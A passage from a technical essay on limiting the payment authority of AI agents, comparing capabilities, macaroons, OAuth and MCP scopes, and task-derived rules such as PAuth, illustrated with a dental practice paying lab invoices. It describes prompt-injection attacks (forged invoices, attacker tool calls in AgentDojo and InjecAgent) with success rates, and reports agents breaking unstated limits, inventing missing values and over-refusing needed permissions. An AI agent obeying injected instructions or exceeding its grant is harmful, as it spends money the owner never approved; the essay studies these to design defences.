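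A harder test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already fooled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the task, and never with it. The defence also cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that altered things such as scheduled payments from 90.5% to 12.1%.

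The defence also reduced the share of users' banking requests that the agent completed, from 68.8% to 50.0%. Simulating human approval for some of the blocked actions raised this to 58.8%. The tasks were all synthetic, so the drop in a real practice could be larger or smaller.

The prohibited pairs protect only against combinations that somebody has listed. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks, but removing one pair let 39.9% of them through. A task's declared purpose can also lift a prohibition in advance. The lab job would need such an exemption if the practice banned reading and paying in the same session, since the agent has to read an invoice before paying it. The ban would then not apply to the task in which a false invoice could do the most damage.

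### Taking authority back

Miller and colleagues show how to make a capability useless even though its holder keeps the reference, which answers the common objection that capabilities can't be revoked. The manager's software gives the agent a reference to a *forwarder*, a small program that passes requests on to the lab payment function, instead of a direct reference to the function. When the manager turns the forwarder off, the agent's reference stops working, and so does any copy the agent has given to a sub-agent.

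The bank can disable an original macaroon and everything derived from it by deleting its record of the root key. It can also issue macaroons that last only minutes, or require fresh proof from a revocation service with each request.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a conventional token's contents stay fixed after issue, and that a chain of agents may need several such tokens nested inside one another. In their design, the system keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checks it at each request. This requires the map to be available and correct whenever an agent acts. Withdrawing a delegation affects the next request without anyone having to track down old tokens, but neither this design nor the methods above can recover money that has already left the account.

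### Stolen tokens

A macaroon is a *bearer token*, so anyone who holds it can use it. A program can pass the capabilities that Miller and colleagues favour only to another program it already has a reference to, but an agent could paste a macaroon into an email to a stranger. The conditions limit the harm, since a thief with the agent's macaroon could pay only the lab, and only until Friday. A stolen macaroon for reading patient bills would do much more harm.

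The bank can make a stolen macaroon harder to use by binding it to a key. Birgisson and colleagues describe a condition that requires each request to include a message signed with a particular private key. A thief who copies only the macaroon cannot use it. The key should sit in the program around the model, where the model cannot read or repeat it.

Binding makes delegation more awkward. A sub-agent cannot remove the key condition or any other condition, so it must either send its requests through the agent that holds the key or get a new macaroon from the bank. Binding also does not protect against prompt injection. If an invoice tricks the agent into making a request, that request still comes from the rightful holder with a valid signature.

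### A valid capability used at the wrong moment

The discussion so far has assumed narrow capabilities. Giving the agent a single capability for the payments service, with the account number as a value to fill in, would recreate the confused deputy problem. The authority would come from the capability and the account number from the invoice, just as the compiler's authority and the billing file's name came from different people. Miller and colleagues give a similar example from operating systems, where one so-called capability lets a program change the ownership of any file on the machine.

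Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly points to the resource, but not those in which the attacker's input only influences the deputy's choice among its own capabilities. Programs can avoid the problem under certain restrictions, but Rajani and colleagues concede that these make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where data came from works under looser restrictions.

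At the practice, somebody might send a convincing second copy of the €610 invoice. The agent holds a valid capability to pay the lab, the amount is under €1,000 and it is only Wednesday, so the bank pays twice. The InjecAgent results suggest that this gap is large. Of the 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm instead of data theft, 60.4% succeeded against Muruaga's defence, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The defence is not designed to check the values in such an action.

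The practice could narrow the capability further, so that it allows one payment of exactly €610 for one invoice number and then stops working. The agent could not then use it to pay a second copy of the invoice. But a person or program must decide that the invoice matches an order before issuing the capability. If the agent makes that decision, a forged invoice can mislead it at that step.

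## Why access requests fixed in advance fit agents badly

A macaroon can tie a payment permission to one payee, one amount and one deadline, but a practice that connects an agent to its bank is more likely to use ordinary OAuth tokens. Under OAuth, an application requests a list of scopes, the person approves them once, and the service issues a token. This works well when the programmer knew in advance what the application would need, but an agent finds out what it needs during the task, after the person has approved the list.

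### What the manager approves

Suppose the bank offers its functions to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under the current rules, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, a connection works like this:

1. The software that runs the agent sends the bank's server a request without a token. The server refuses it and names the scopes it requires, such as "transactions:read" and "payments:send".
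2. The software looks up the bank's *authorisation server*, which asks for consent and issues tokens, and opens a browser window there.
3. The manager logs in, sees the list of scopes and approves it.
4. The authorisation server returns a code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to every later request. The bank's server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server and that its scopes cover the request.

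If the server specifies no scopes in step 1, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should include only the scopes needed for basic functions, but if a bank published all its scopes, the software would request them all.

Very little of the manager's instruction reaches the bank.

| | What the manager meant | What the token contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoices | Those due this week that match an order | Nothing |
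| How much | €420, €610 and €1,150 | Nothing |
| To whom | The lab | Nothing |
| How often | Once per invoice | Nothing |
| Until when | The end of the lab job | An expiry time, perhaps an hour away |

The practice's payee list and payment limits may still stop a bad payment, but somebody has to enforce them separately.

### Kinds of action and exact operations

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that scopes are the wrong sort of permission for agents, because a scope permits "transfer" in general while a user's task calls for a specific *operation*, such as "transfer €420 to the lab". To illustrate the gap, they simulated calls that kept the right kind of action but changed the amount or recipient. All of these calls necessarily passed an OAuth-style check, because the check doesn't cover the amount or recipient.

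Finer scopes, such as "pay the lab up to €500", would limit an agent more precisely, but each added detail multiplies the number of scopes. A bank with 40 payees and ten bands of amounts would need 400 scopes, and limiting each to a particular week of the year would raise the total to 20,800. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, call this "scope explosion". Their example is a home with hundreds of smart devices, whose owner would face a consent screen listing thousands of scopes.

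Scopes fixed in advance also have to divide amounts into steps. To pay the €420 invoice, the agent needs the "up to €500" scope, which would let it overpay by up to €80. Smaller steps reduce the possible overpayment but require more scopes, and one-cent steps up to €1,000 would require 100,000 scopes for each payee.

Some values do not exist yet when the user consents. Sharma and colleagues give the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the amount depends on the balance Citi reports later. Similarly, the practice's manager does not know on Monday which invoices match the orders, and the agent can find out only by reading them.

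Missing values are the hardest of these problems. A bank can let each request specify its own amount and payee instead of defining a separate scope for every combination, but this doesn't work if the amount hasn't been worked out when the request is made.

Sharma and colleagues point out that OAuth grants too much permission even when the user's instruction is clear. For "transfer exactly $100 to Bob", it would grant permission to transfer any amount to anyone. A spending cap doesn't solve this, because a $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499 when the user said to pay $100. Asking the user to confirm every call would supply the missing details, but they expect users to tire of this and switch on automatic approval. Their system, PAuth, has each server work out from the user's signed instruction which calls to expect.

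### Putting the values into the request

OAuth already has an extension for sending exact values. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a format in which an application describes the permission it wants field by field. Adapting their payment example, the practice's agent could ask for this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "420.00"},
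  "creditorName": "Dental lab",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1042"
}
```

The authorisation server shows the manager these details and issues a token for this payment only. One request type with a few fields replaces the thousands of scopes, and amounts don't have to be grouped into bands.

Sharma and colleagues object that each call still needs its own permission, which amounts to confirming every step. This is a little harsh for the lab job, because one request can list several payments, so the manager could approve all three invoices on one screen. The agent would first need a separate permission to read the invoices and orders, but two consent screens seem tolerable for a weekly job.

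The format works less well when the agent finds values one at a time because, as Chen and colleagues note, it assumes that the agent knows them when it requests access. The person consenting can fill some gaps, for example by choosing which bank accounts to share, but cannot supply a price that the agent has yet to find.

Each bank also decides what the fields mean. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' sample reply, the token for a single €123.50 payment lasts an hour and can be renewed. None of the fields shown limits the token to one payment. A sensible bank would refuse a second payment, but the practice would have to read that bank's documentation to be sure.

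There is also no standard way to compare two requests, so general-purpose software cannot reliably tell whether a new one exceeds what the manager approved. A short request can be broader than it looks. An entry that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the records "orders" and "payees" covers all four combinations, including permission to change the payee list. The agent has to send separate entries to get read access to one and write access to the other.

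### Shorter lives for tokens

A thief who steals a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it. The short lifetime does much less to limit the agent's own mistakes, because an agent that sends one payment a second can send 600 in ten minutes unless a spending limit stops it.

It is also hard to predict how long a task will take. If the lab job takes four minutes and the token lasts an hour, the agent keeps its payment authority for another 56 minutes. But if nobody approves the €1,150 payment until Thursday, the token expires before the job is finished.

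For long jobs, the authorisation server can issue a *refresh token*, which the software exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents that keep working after the user has left. But they also undo much of the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because a single consent may allow weeks of access even if each access token expires after ten minutes.

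In *Policy and Lifecycle Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests*, Chen and Su (2026) propose revoking a token when its task ends instead of waiting for it to expire. The request would include a task number and a list of states that end the task, such as "completed" or "cancelled". When the task reached one of these states, the system running it would notify the authorisation server, which would revoke the token immediately. The bank would also have to check for revocations, since the token's expiry date would still be in the future. The token would keep an ordinary expiry time in case the notification never arrived. The proposal was an early draft for an internet standard, and the draft expired in August 2026.

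### Asking for more along the way

MCP also lets an agent start with few scopes and request others as it needs them. If the agent tries to pay with a token that only allows reading, the bank's server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The software then prompts the manager to approve a new token and retries the payment. This is better than granting every scope at the start, because an agent that never needs to make payments doesn't get permission to make them.

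When a server requires certain scopes, the Model Context Protocol rules say the software should next request those scopes plus all the scopes it has already requested. This is a weakness because the set of requested scopes can never shrink if it changes only in this way.

The practice's agent might begin the week with "transactions:read" and add "payments:send" to pay the lab. On Thursday the manager asks only for a list of recent transactions. The agent still has permission to make payments while it reads the description fields, which any stranger can write in by sending two cents.

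The rule spares the manager extra interruptions. Servers only have to name the scopes needed for the current request, so software that asked for those alone would lose its other scopes and have to ask the manager for them again. The rule is a recommendation, so careful software could drop "payments:send" after the lab job, but the manager would then see another consent screen next week.

A server may also choose which scope to require based on the values in the request. The bank could require "payments:small" for €420 and "payments:large" for €1,150, which would give the practice rough tiers. But once the manager had approved "payments:large", the next large payment would go through without further approval.

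MCP calls this procedure "step-up authorization", which can be mistaken for a requirement that a person consent again. WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, illustrates the difference with an agent that asks to delete a live database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the request proceeds without anyone checking that the user is still there.

A consent request may make little sense to the person who receives it. Chen and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant on Monday to help plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon the user gets a request for the scope "parks.book", with no mention of the picnic, the park or the fee. OAuth has no standard way to attach the reason for a request, or to let the user ask which park it is for before deciding.

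### Calls that return new powers

A request can have every value right and still give an agent powers that nobody meant it to have. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated computer that can only read data. The agent orders the right product, pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, and the purchase passes every check. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential that works on outside networks.

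Spending limits are a poor way to control how much power an agent gains, because a service's price doesn't reliably reflect the power it provides. An agent allowed one helper might sign up for four free ones under different names. It might also get a refund on a $20 purchase and still have a working credential from it.

Suppose the lab keeps its invoices on a customer website, and the agent registers an account there to fetch a missing invoice. The account may also allow the agent to order crowns on credit. The practice's bank limits would not apply until the bill arrived.

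Cloud companies guard against particular cases. Amazon's cloud service, for example, separates permission to start a computer from permission to attach a given set of powers to it. Zhu and Wang want a general version, in which software outside the agent quarantines every new account or credential. The software queries the supplier about what the new resource can do and activates it only if those powers fit the task's limits.

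In tests, Zhu and Wang's rules accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang specified these sequences themselves, so the tests are evidence that the rules are consistent, but they don't measure how often agents acquire excess powers in ordinary work. The scheme also needs trustworthy information from suppliers. When that information is missing or unclear, the resource stays locked, even if it is harmless.

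### Permission that outlives the job

An agent can also keep permissions after it no longer needs them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must copy a new setting from one file to another. The agent receives access to the second file when it reaches that step. Once the tests pass, a control system called PORTICO withdraws the access and rejects any attempt to use the old reference.

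Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after the relevant step had ended, while the other system, as expected, allowed all ten. The more useful result is that both systems completed the same tasks, so withdrawing access early did no harm, at least in these small, controlled trials.

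PORTICO relies on a trusted event, such as a passed test, to mark the end of a step, and the agent cannot reopen the step just by asking. Office work often lacks a signal this clear. By Monday afternoon the practice's agent may have paid €420 and €610 while the €1,150 invoice waits for approval. Closing the whole job would prevent payment of that invoice, but leaving the job open would keep all the agent's payment permissions active. A separate permission for each invoice would avoid both problems.

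Revocation may come too late for work already under way. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a delayed operation can outlast its approval. The manager might dispute the €610 invoice on Wednesday, after the agent has scheduled the payment for Friday. Revoking the token stops new requests, but to stop the scheduled payment, the bank has to check the agent's authority again on Friday. The agent may also pay twice if the bank's confirmation gets lost, because it may assume the first payment failed and retry.

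OAuth's standard revocation method deals with one token at a time, and Chen and colleagues find no standard command for cancelling everything connected with one task. A firm can keep its own record of which permissions belong to which task. Auth0 sells access-control software, and its post *Intent, Not Just Permissions* shows an application deleting an agent's permissions when a task finishes. The post also warns that the permissions remain if the deletion fails.

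### What a fixed grant does well

Fixed grants still have several advantages. The owner can read a short list of scopes, and an auditor can look it up later. The list does not change with what the agent reads, and checking a request against it does not require interpreting the manager's sentence.

Having no consent screen may be worse. Chen and colleagues describe a user whose note-taking service doesn't offer one, so the only practical option is to copy a permanent key into the agent's settings. The key gives the agent full access and then disappears from the user's view.

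Tabata argues that agents do not need a fundamentally new model of identity and access management, because established OAuth practices still apply. This seems right for the matters Tabata discusses, such as checking which server issued a token and keeping credentials with the server they belong to. But verifying where a token came from does not establish whether the lab is owed €610.

It makes more sense to use a fixed grant as an outer limit and decide on exact operations within it. Chen and colleagues suggest extending Rich Authorization Requests this way. A user might approve up to $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles, and the agent would then send exact requests for the server to check against those limits. At the practice, the manager could approve payments of up to €1,000 each, only to the lab, until Friday. The bank would accept €420 for the smallest invoice without another consent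 screen. It would also accept €999 for the same invoice, unless somebody had turned "if they match our orders" into a rule software could check.

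## Turning a plain-language instruction into an enforceable rule

A colleague who knows the practice could follow the instruction "Pay the lab invoices due this week if they match our orders", but a bank's software cannot apply it because it contains no amount, account number or test for a match. A person or program must first translate the instruction into what Surapani and colleagues call an *authorisation envelope*, a machine-readable statement of the permitted operations, records and recipients, the period they apply to, and how far the agent may delegate the work.

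### Limiting tasks and limiting resources

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *task scoping* from *resource scoping*. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows an agent may carry out, such as drafting a financial report. Resource scoping specifies which data, tools and services it may use or change. The two overlap, because an agent that cannot reach the bank account cannot pay anyone from it.

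Resources are easier to control than tasks. A firm can list its folders and databases and mark one as read-only, and ordinary software will enforce that the same way every time. Tasks are often open-ended and hard to write as a list of operations. Plain language describes them better, and most people find it easier to write than formal rules.

South and colleagues judge plain language too unreliable to enforce by itself. Terms such as "sensitive data" and "private emails" change meaning with the setting, and a model may resolve conflicting instructions unpredictably. They therefore propose a hybrid in which the user states the limits in ordinary words, a model converts them into structured rules about resources, and the user reviews the rules before they take effect.

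In an example from South and colleagues, a user lets an agent read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but wants it kept out of the financial folders. The model lists the projectAlpha resources and adds a ban on "financials2023". The user then corrects the rules if necessary and approves them. This review needs some care because the user asked to protect financial folders in general, but the rule names only one. If the firm also has a folder called "payroll", only a reviewer who remembers it will notice the gap. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the model's translation to future work.

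The hybrid would suit the part of the lab job that involves reading records. A model could turn the manager's sentence into a rule that allows access to invoices, orders and bank transactions but not patient bills, and the manager could check that rule in seconds. The hybrid is much less suited to making payments, because a rule about resources applies equally to a payment of €420 and one of €42,000.

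### Predicted, compiled or written by hand

Michael and Roesner also classified the 21 proposed systems in their survey by how each one derives the rule it enforces from the user's input.

| Where the rule comes from | Systems | What this would mean at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model predicts it from the request or its context | 7 | The manager types only the lab instruction |
| A model compiles it from a policy the user states | 4 | The manager also writes "never pay an invoice without an order" |
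| A fixed program translates the user's choices | 2 | The manager ticks boxes, and software works out the permissions |
| The system uses the user's own rule unchanged | 9 | The manager sets a payee and a maximum amount |

The numbers do not add up to 21 because one system, AC4A, offers three of these methods and another keeps no internal rule.

A predicted rule takes the manager no effort, but it is a guess about what the manager wants. A rule that the manager writes directly involves no guessing, but somebody has to learn how to write it. Progent, for example, checks tool calls against programmable rules in a specialised format. Compiled rules are a middle option in which the manager writes ordinary sentences and a model translates them into a rule, though it may misread them.

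Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: low effort for the user, specifications with a formal basis such as logic or a typed language, and *deterministic* enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same call. Twelve systems kept effort low, eleven had formal specifications and twelve enforced their rules deterministically. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two others had formal specifications, but none fully combined all three qualities.

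Michael and Roesner think the combination is technically possible, because several systems achieve two of the three. The difficulty may be that a formal specification needs a definite meaning, while a system that requires little effort from its users has to start with a plain-language sentence that may not have one.

### Checking a compiled rule

Language models are already good at writing the code for access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the requirements reliably.

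*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to settle what the requirements mean before a model writes the final rules in Cedar, a language for access rules that a program can analyse mathematically. When a model wrote Cedar rules directly from the requirements, they allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared reference policy in 132 of 200 cases (66.0%). With AutoCedar, the same model's rules did so in 178 cases (89.0%).

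AutoCedar breaks the requirements into single conditions and shows each one in plain English next to the sentence it came from. A person or another model approves or rejects each condition. From the approved conditions, the software calculates *floors*, the requests the final policy must allow, and *ceilings*, the most it may allow. A model then writes the policy. A verifier checks the policy against the floors and ceilings for all possible requests, whereas ordinary testing would try only a sample. If the policy violates a floor or ceiling, the verifier sends the model a counterexample.

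These checks can all miss errors in the basic vocabulary. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, a musician uses an app to share an album with her band. If the records label some users only as "band member", a member of any band can download the album. The later checks use the same label, so they cannot detect the mistake, and the reviewer has to catch it at the start. The practice could make a similar mistake with "our orders". If its software checks only that an order number exists, a lab invoice could match an order for gloves from another supplier.

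Even with AutoCedar, 22 of the 200 policies differed from the reference policy in what they allowed or refused. Testing a finished policy does not replace careful review. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system, Text2NGAC, whose five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors its developers planted in correct policies. The newer design has the model fill in a template, which a fixed compiler turns into a policy. This should reduce coding errors, but a template filled in with the wrong meaning still produces a wrong policy.

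### Matching a task to scopes

Another line of work keeps OAuth's scopes and tries to choose them automatically for each task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which a trusted intermediary passes the user's original request to the authorisation server. When the agent asks for scopes, a model on the server judges whether the task needs each one.

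El Helou and colleagues had a model write test tasks that required one, two or three tools from a set of real MCP servers. The judging model made the right decision on 96% of tools in one-tool tasks, 86% in two-tool tasks and 72% in three-tool tasks. Most of the extra mistakes were refusals. In three-tool tasks, the model approved only 57% of the tools the agent needed. If those decisions were independent, the agent would be refused at least one needed tool in 1 − 0.57³, or about 81%, of tasks, which is close to the combined wrongful refusal rate of 78% that they found. The lab job needs at least four tools, to fetch invoices, look up orders, search transactions and pay.

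*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system that grants more unnecessary permissions to avoid such refusals. The system ranks the available permissions by how closely their descriptions resemble the task, grants the top few and puts them in a macaroon. An administrator sets the maximum number of permissions it can grant. The results below come from El Helou and colleagues' dataset, in which no task needs more than three permissions.

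| Maximum granted | Tasks that got everything they needed | Granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

A maximum of ten looks like a reasonable compromise, and it withholds more than 99% of the unnecessary permissions the system could have granted. But about three-quarters of the permissions the agent receives are still unnecessary. Veski and colleagues expect agents to narrow their permissions further when they delegate work, but that offers little protection if an invoice has already misled the agent doing the narrowing.

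There may also be no single correct set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's tables of the scopes that authorise each function of 517 programming interfaces. Where a function has several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google lets the developer choose. The right set also depends on how the agent does the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent might process records locally or send them to an outside service. If the agent planned to send them, a system that perfectly matched permissions to the plan would allow it, even though the user's task could be done without that permission. They recommend first looking for an adequate plan that fits within the existing permissions.

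Some work on task-based permissions does not address how to translate plain-language instructions into rules. For the tests in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers specified each task's permitted actions and resources themselves. The basic tier of IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, would let OAuth servers record an approved task and stop issuing permissions for it once someone revokes it. It leaves checks on individual actions to a separate enforcement layer, which the draft describes as necessary for agents whose actions have serious consequences.

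### How PAuth works out the expected payment

Matching a task to the "send payments" scope still says nothing about how much to send. PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for OAuth's scopes, derives the amount and recipient as well. In their main example, a user writes, in effect, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles this as follows:

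1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it unnoticed.
2. Citi and Chase each receive the signed text. On each bank's own server, a language model translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which allows tool calls, arithmetic, conditions and a few operations on lists. If the program breaks the restrictions, the model gets two more attempts. If those fail too, the server uses an empty program, which authorises nothing.
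3. Ordinary software cuts the program down to the parts that affect calls to that bank. The result is a *slice*, a description of the call the bank should expect. Chase never runs it as a program.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an *envelope*, a signed record that ties the number to where it came from, which in this case is a balance request for this card.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature and compares the request with its slice.

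In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my card)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from: my account, to: Citi, amount: balance / 4)
```

Chase puts 1,200 in place of the balance. The condition holds because 1,200 is more than 1,000, and the expected amount is 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. The agent asked to send $300 to Citi, so the payment goes through. If it had asked to send $301, Chase would ask the user whether to send it. Chase would also ask the user about a request to send $300 to John.

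The agent could not get a larger payment approved by claiming that the balance was $4,000, because it cannot forge Citi's signature. Nobody needs to know the balance in advance either, because a slice can contain a formula to be filled in when Citi supplies the number. With a macaroon, whoever adds a condition has to set its limit at that time.

The same method can determine who gets paid. In one test task, the agent must refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice searches the ten most recent transactions for an incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and allows a refund only to its sender, so the agent can't choose the recipient itself. But if a stranger had also sent 10.00, the slice would select whichever payment the bank listed first. The bank's signature proves that the payment arrived, but not that the friend sent it.

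PAuth, which is not among Michael and Roesner's 21 systems, comes close to combining the three qualities they looked for. The user writes one task description, the translation follows a fixed grammar, and the final comparison is deterministic. PAuth would probably still fall short of their standard, because a language model writes a new program for every task, and they do not count enforcement as deterministic when a model generates the code for it.

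### What AuthBench measured

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and five new shopping tasks. They also created 634 calls that the tasks did not justify. Some changed an amount or recipient, some used a tool the task did not need, and some skipped a condition such as a spending limit.

| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Unjustified calls stopped |
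|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Fully specified wording | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" here means that PAuth prompted the user for permission. It never refuses a call by itself, so a user who clicks "yes" without reading can still approve a thief's payment. PAuth should produce far fewer prompts than a system that prompts the user on every call, and each one shows the exact amount and recipient. But the benchmark did not test how people respond to the prompts.

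The 29 tasks that needed a question either left out a detail or referred to information stored elsewhere. One said, "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month." The fully specified version added that the scheduled transaction labelled "Rent" should be set to 1,200.00. People often write to an assistant in the first style, so the 71% figure is a better guide to everyday use than the 100% figure. It is still slightly high, because it includes five shopping tasks that Sharma and colleagues wrote to be complete from the start. Without those, 66 of 95 tasks passed, or 69%.

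Translation cost only $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them faithful, but 100 tasks is a small sample for judging how often a model will misread an instruction that moves money. Even on equally easy tasks, finding no errors in 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of almost 3%.

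### What PAuth takes for granted

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours their system, since the tasks are mostly unambiguous and all the necessary tools are available. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that an agent could restate its interpretation for the user to confirm. That separation is fair given PAuth's purpose, since OAuth grants too much even when an instruction is clear. But the practice has to deal with both ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions before it can pay the lab.

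PAuth also depends on the model that translates the task. An attacker cannot easily plant instructions for that model, because it receives only the user's task and the descriptions of the available tools. Sharma and colleagues argue that an accidental translation error will nearly always lead to an extra question instead of a bad payment, because a wrong rule would let a thief's request through only if it happened to contain the thief's account number and amount.

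That argument works for garbled values but not for missing conditions. Suppose the bank's model leaves out the words "if they match our orders". The slice would then accept whatever amount appeared on an invoice from the lab, so an invoice for crowns that nobody had ordered would pass without any coincidence. AuthBench included attempts by the agent to skip a condition, but the slices in those tests correctly contained that condition.

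The servers also have to report their own data accurately. Citi is the authority on a Citi balance, so nobody else can check it, and the lab is likewise the authority on what it has billed. If the lab's server signs an invoice for €650 when the agreed price was €610, the signature is genuine but the amount is wrong. Only comparing the invoice with the practice's own order would reveal the error.

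Many small firms receive invoices as PDF attachments, which are awkward for PAuth. When a model has to extract a value from a file, the slice marks that value as unpredictable and no request can match it, so the manager would be asked about each of the three invoices separately. The agent could instead read the invoices first and rewrite the task as "Pay the lab €420, €610 and €1,150", with the amounts highlighted for the manager to check and sign. This would work, but the manager would still be approving each payment by hand, on one screen instead of three.

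The design also reduces privacy. A server must receive the task to compare a call with it, and the software that Sharma and colleagues built sends the task's text to every connected server. The lab instruction reveals little, but "Refund Mrs Keller for the cancelled root canal" would disclose information about a patient's treatment to the bank and perhaps to the practice's email provider.

### What "match" and "due this week" mean

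A careful rule for the lab job has to settle several points that the manager probably never thought about.

| Words in the instruction | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| "due this week" | Due by Friday; due by Sunday; also anything overdue from last week |
| "match" | Same total as the order; same total within a small margin; same items and prices; the crowns must also have arrived |
| "our orders" | Any order from this lab; only orders that the practice has not already paid for |

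Relying on the agent to notice these gaps would be unwise. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models and four programs that connect models to tools on 48 tasks, each written in a complete version and in others with something unclear or missing. When the unclear or missing part was a limit on what the agent could do, the share of runs that finished the task fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the intended limits fell by 73.0 points.

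Some of this drop was inevitable, because in the "missing" versions the evaluators judged agents by rules the agents had never been given. But managers forget to mention rules too, and the resulting violations are hard to spot because the agent correctly reports that it has paid the invoices. Huang and colleagues also studied the questions agents did ask, and estimated that full answers would have let the agents finish some incomplete work but would not have prevented most of the broken limits.

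Telling an agent to ask when in doubt may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Without the instruction, they often chose one interpretation and proceeded. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to make up missing values for tool calls instead of asking.

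Software outside the agent can decide more consistently when to ask. It can apply every plausible reading to the actual invoices and see whether the readings disagree. If readings 1 to *n* would pay the sets of invoices P₁ to Pₙ, the practice could use this rule:

- Pay an invoice that is in every set, P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.
- Leave an invoice unpaid if it is in none of them.
- Ask about any invoice that is in some sets but not others.

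The first set works like AutoCedar's floor, and the union of all the sets works like its ceiling. AutoCedar lets the final policy either allow or refuse the requests in between, but for payments that are hard to recover, it is better to ask.

Suppose all three invoices are due by Friday and the crowns have arrived. The practice's unpaid orders are for €420, €600 and €1,150, and the €610 invoice includes a €10 courier charge that the order does not mention. The €420 invoice qualifies under every reading, so the agent can pay it. The €610 invoice fails under a reading that requires the same total, but passes under one that allows a 2% margin, since 2% above €600 is €612. The €1,150 invoice matches its order under every reading but needs approval because it exceeds €1,000.

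The manager would therefore get one message asking whether to accept the courier charge and whether to release the €1,150. Nobody has to specify whether the week ends on Friday or Sunday, because the answer would not change any payment. These questions are also easier than "What do you mean by match?", which few managers could answer fully. Waiting a day for the reply does little harm if the invoice is not due until Friday.

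Some ambiguities in an instruction can be settled by a fixed rule. Nobody wants to pay twice for the same order, so the software should always exclude orders the practice has already paid for. An overdue invoice from last week is less clear. The manager may well want to pay it, but the instruction does not mention it, so the agent should point it out and leave it unpaid until the manager replies.

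A weakness of the method is that somebody must think of the readings. If nobody considers whether the crowns have arrived, all the listed readings may allow payment for crowns that are still at the lab. A model can help suggest readings, and the practice can add new ones after mistakes.

It also matters who answers the question. The €610 invoice might contain the line "courier charge agreed by phone". Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice the user has already permitted from a request to permit something more. In their example, the agent may use a trusted directory to identify Alice as the approved recipient of a report, but a request in a document to copy in Bob cannot authorise that. Similarly, the agent can take the invoice's number and total from the invoice itself, but not a rule that courier charges count as a match. Limiting the lab to a yes-or-no reply would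 not help, since a single "yes" could still release the money.

The manager might turn the answer into a standing rule, such as "courier charges of up to €15 are fine". That would avoid the same question next week, but it would let the lab add €15 to every invoice without anyone noticing. The practice therefore needs an easy way to find and withdraw the rule. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them.

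### Losing part of the rule on the way to the bank

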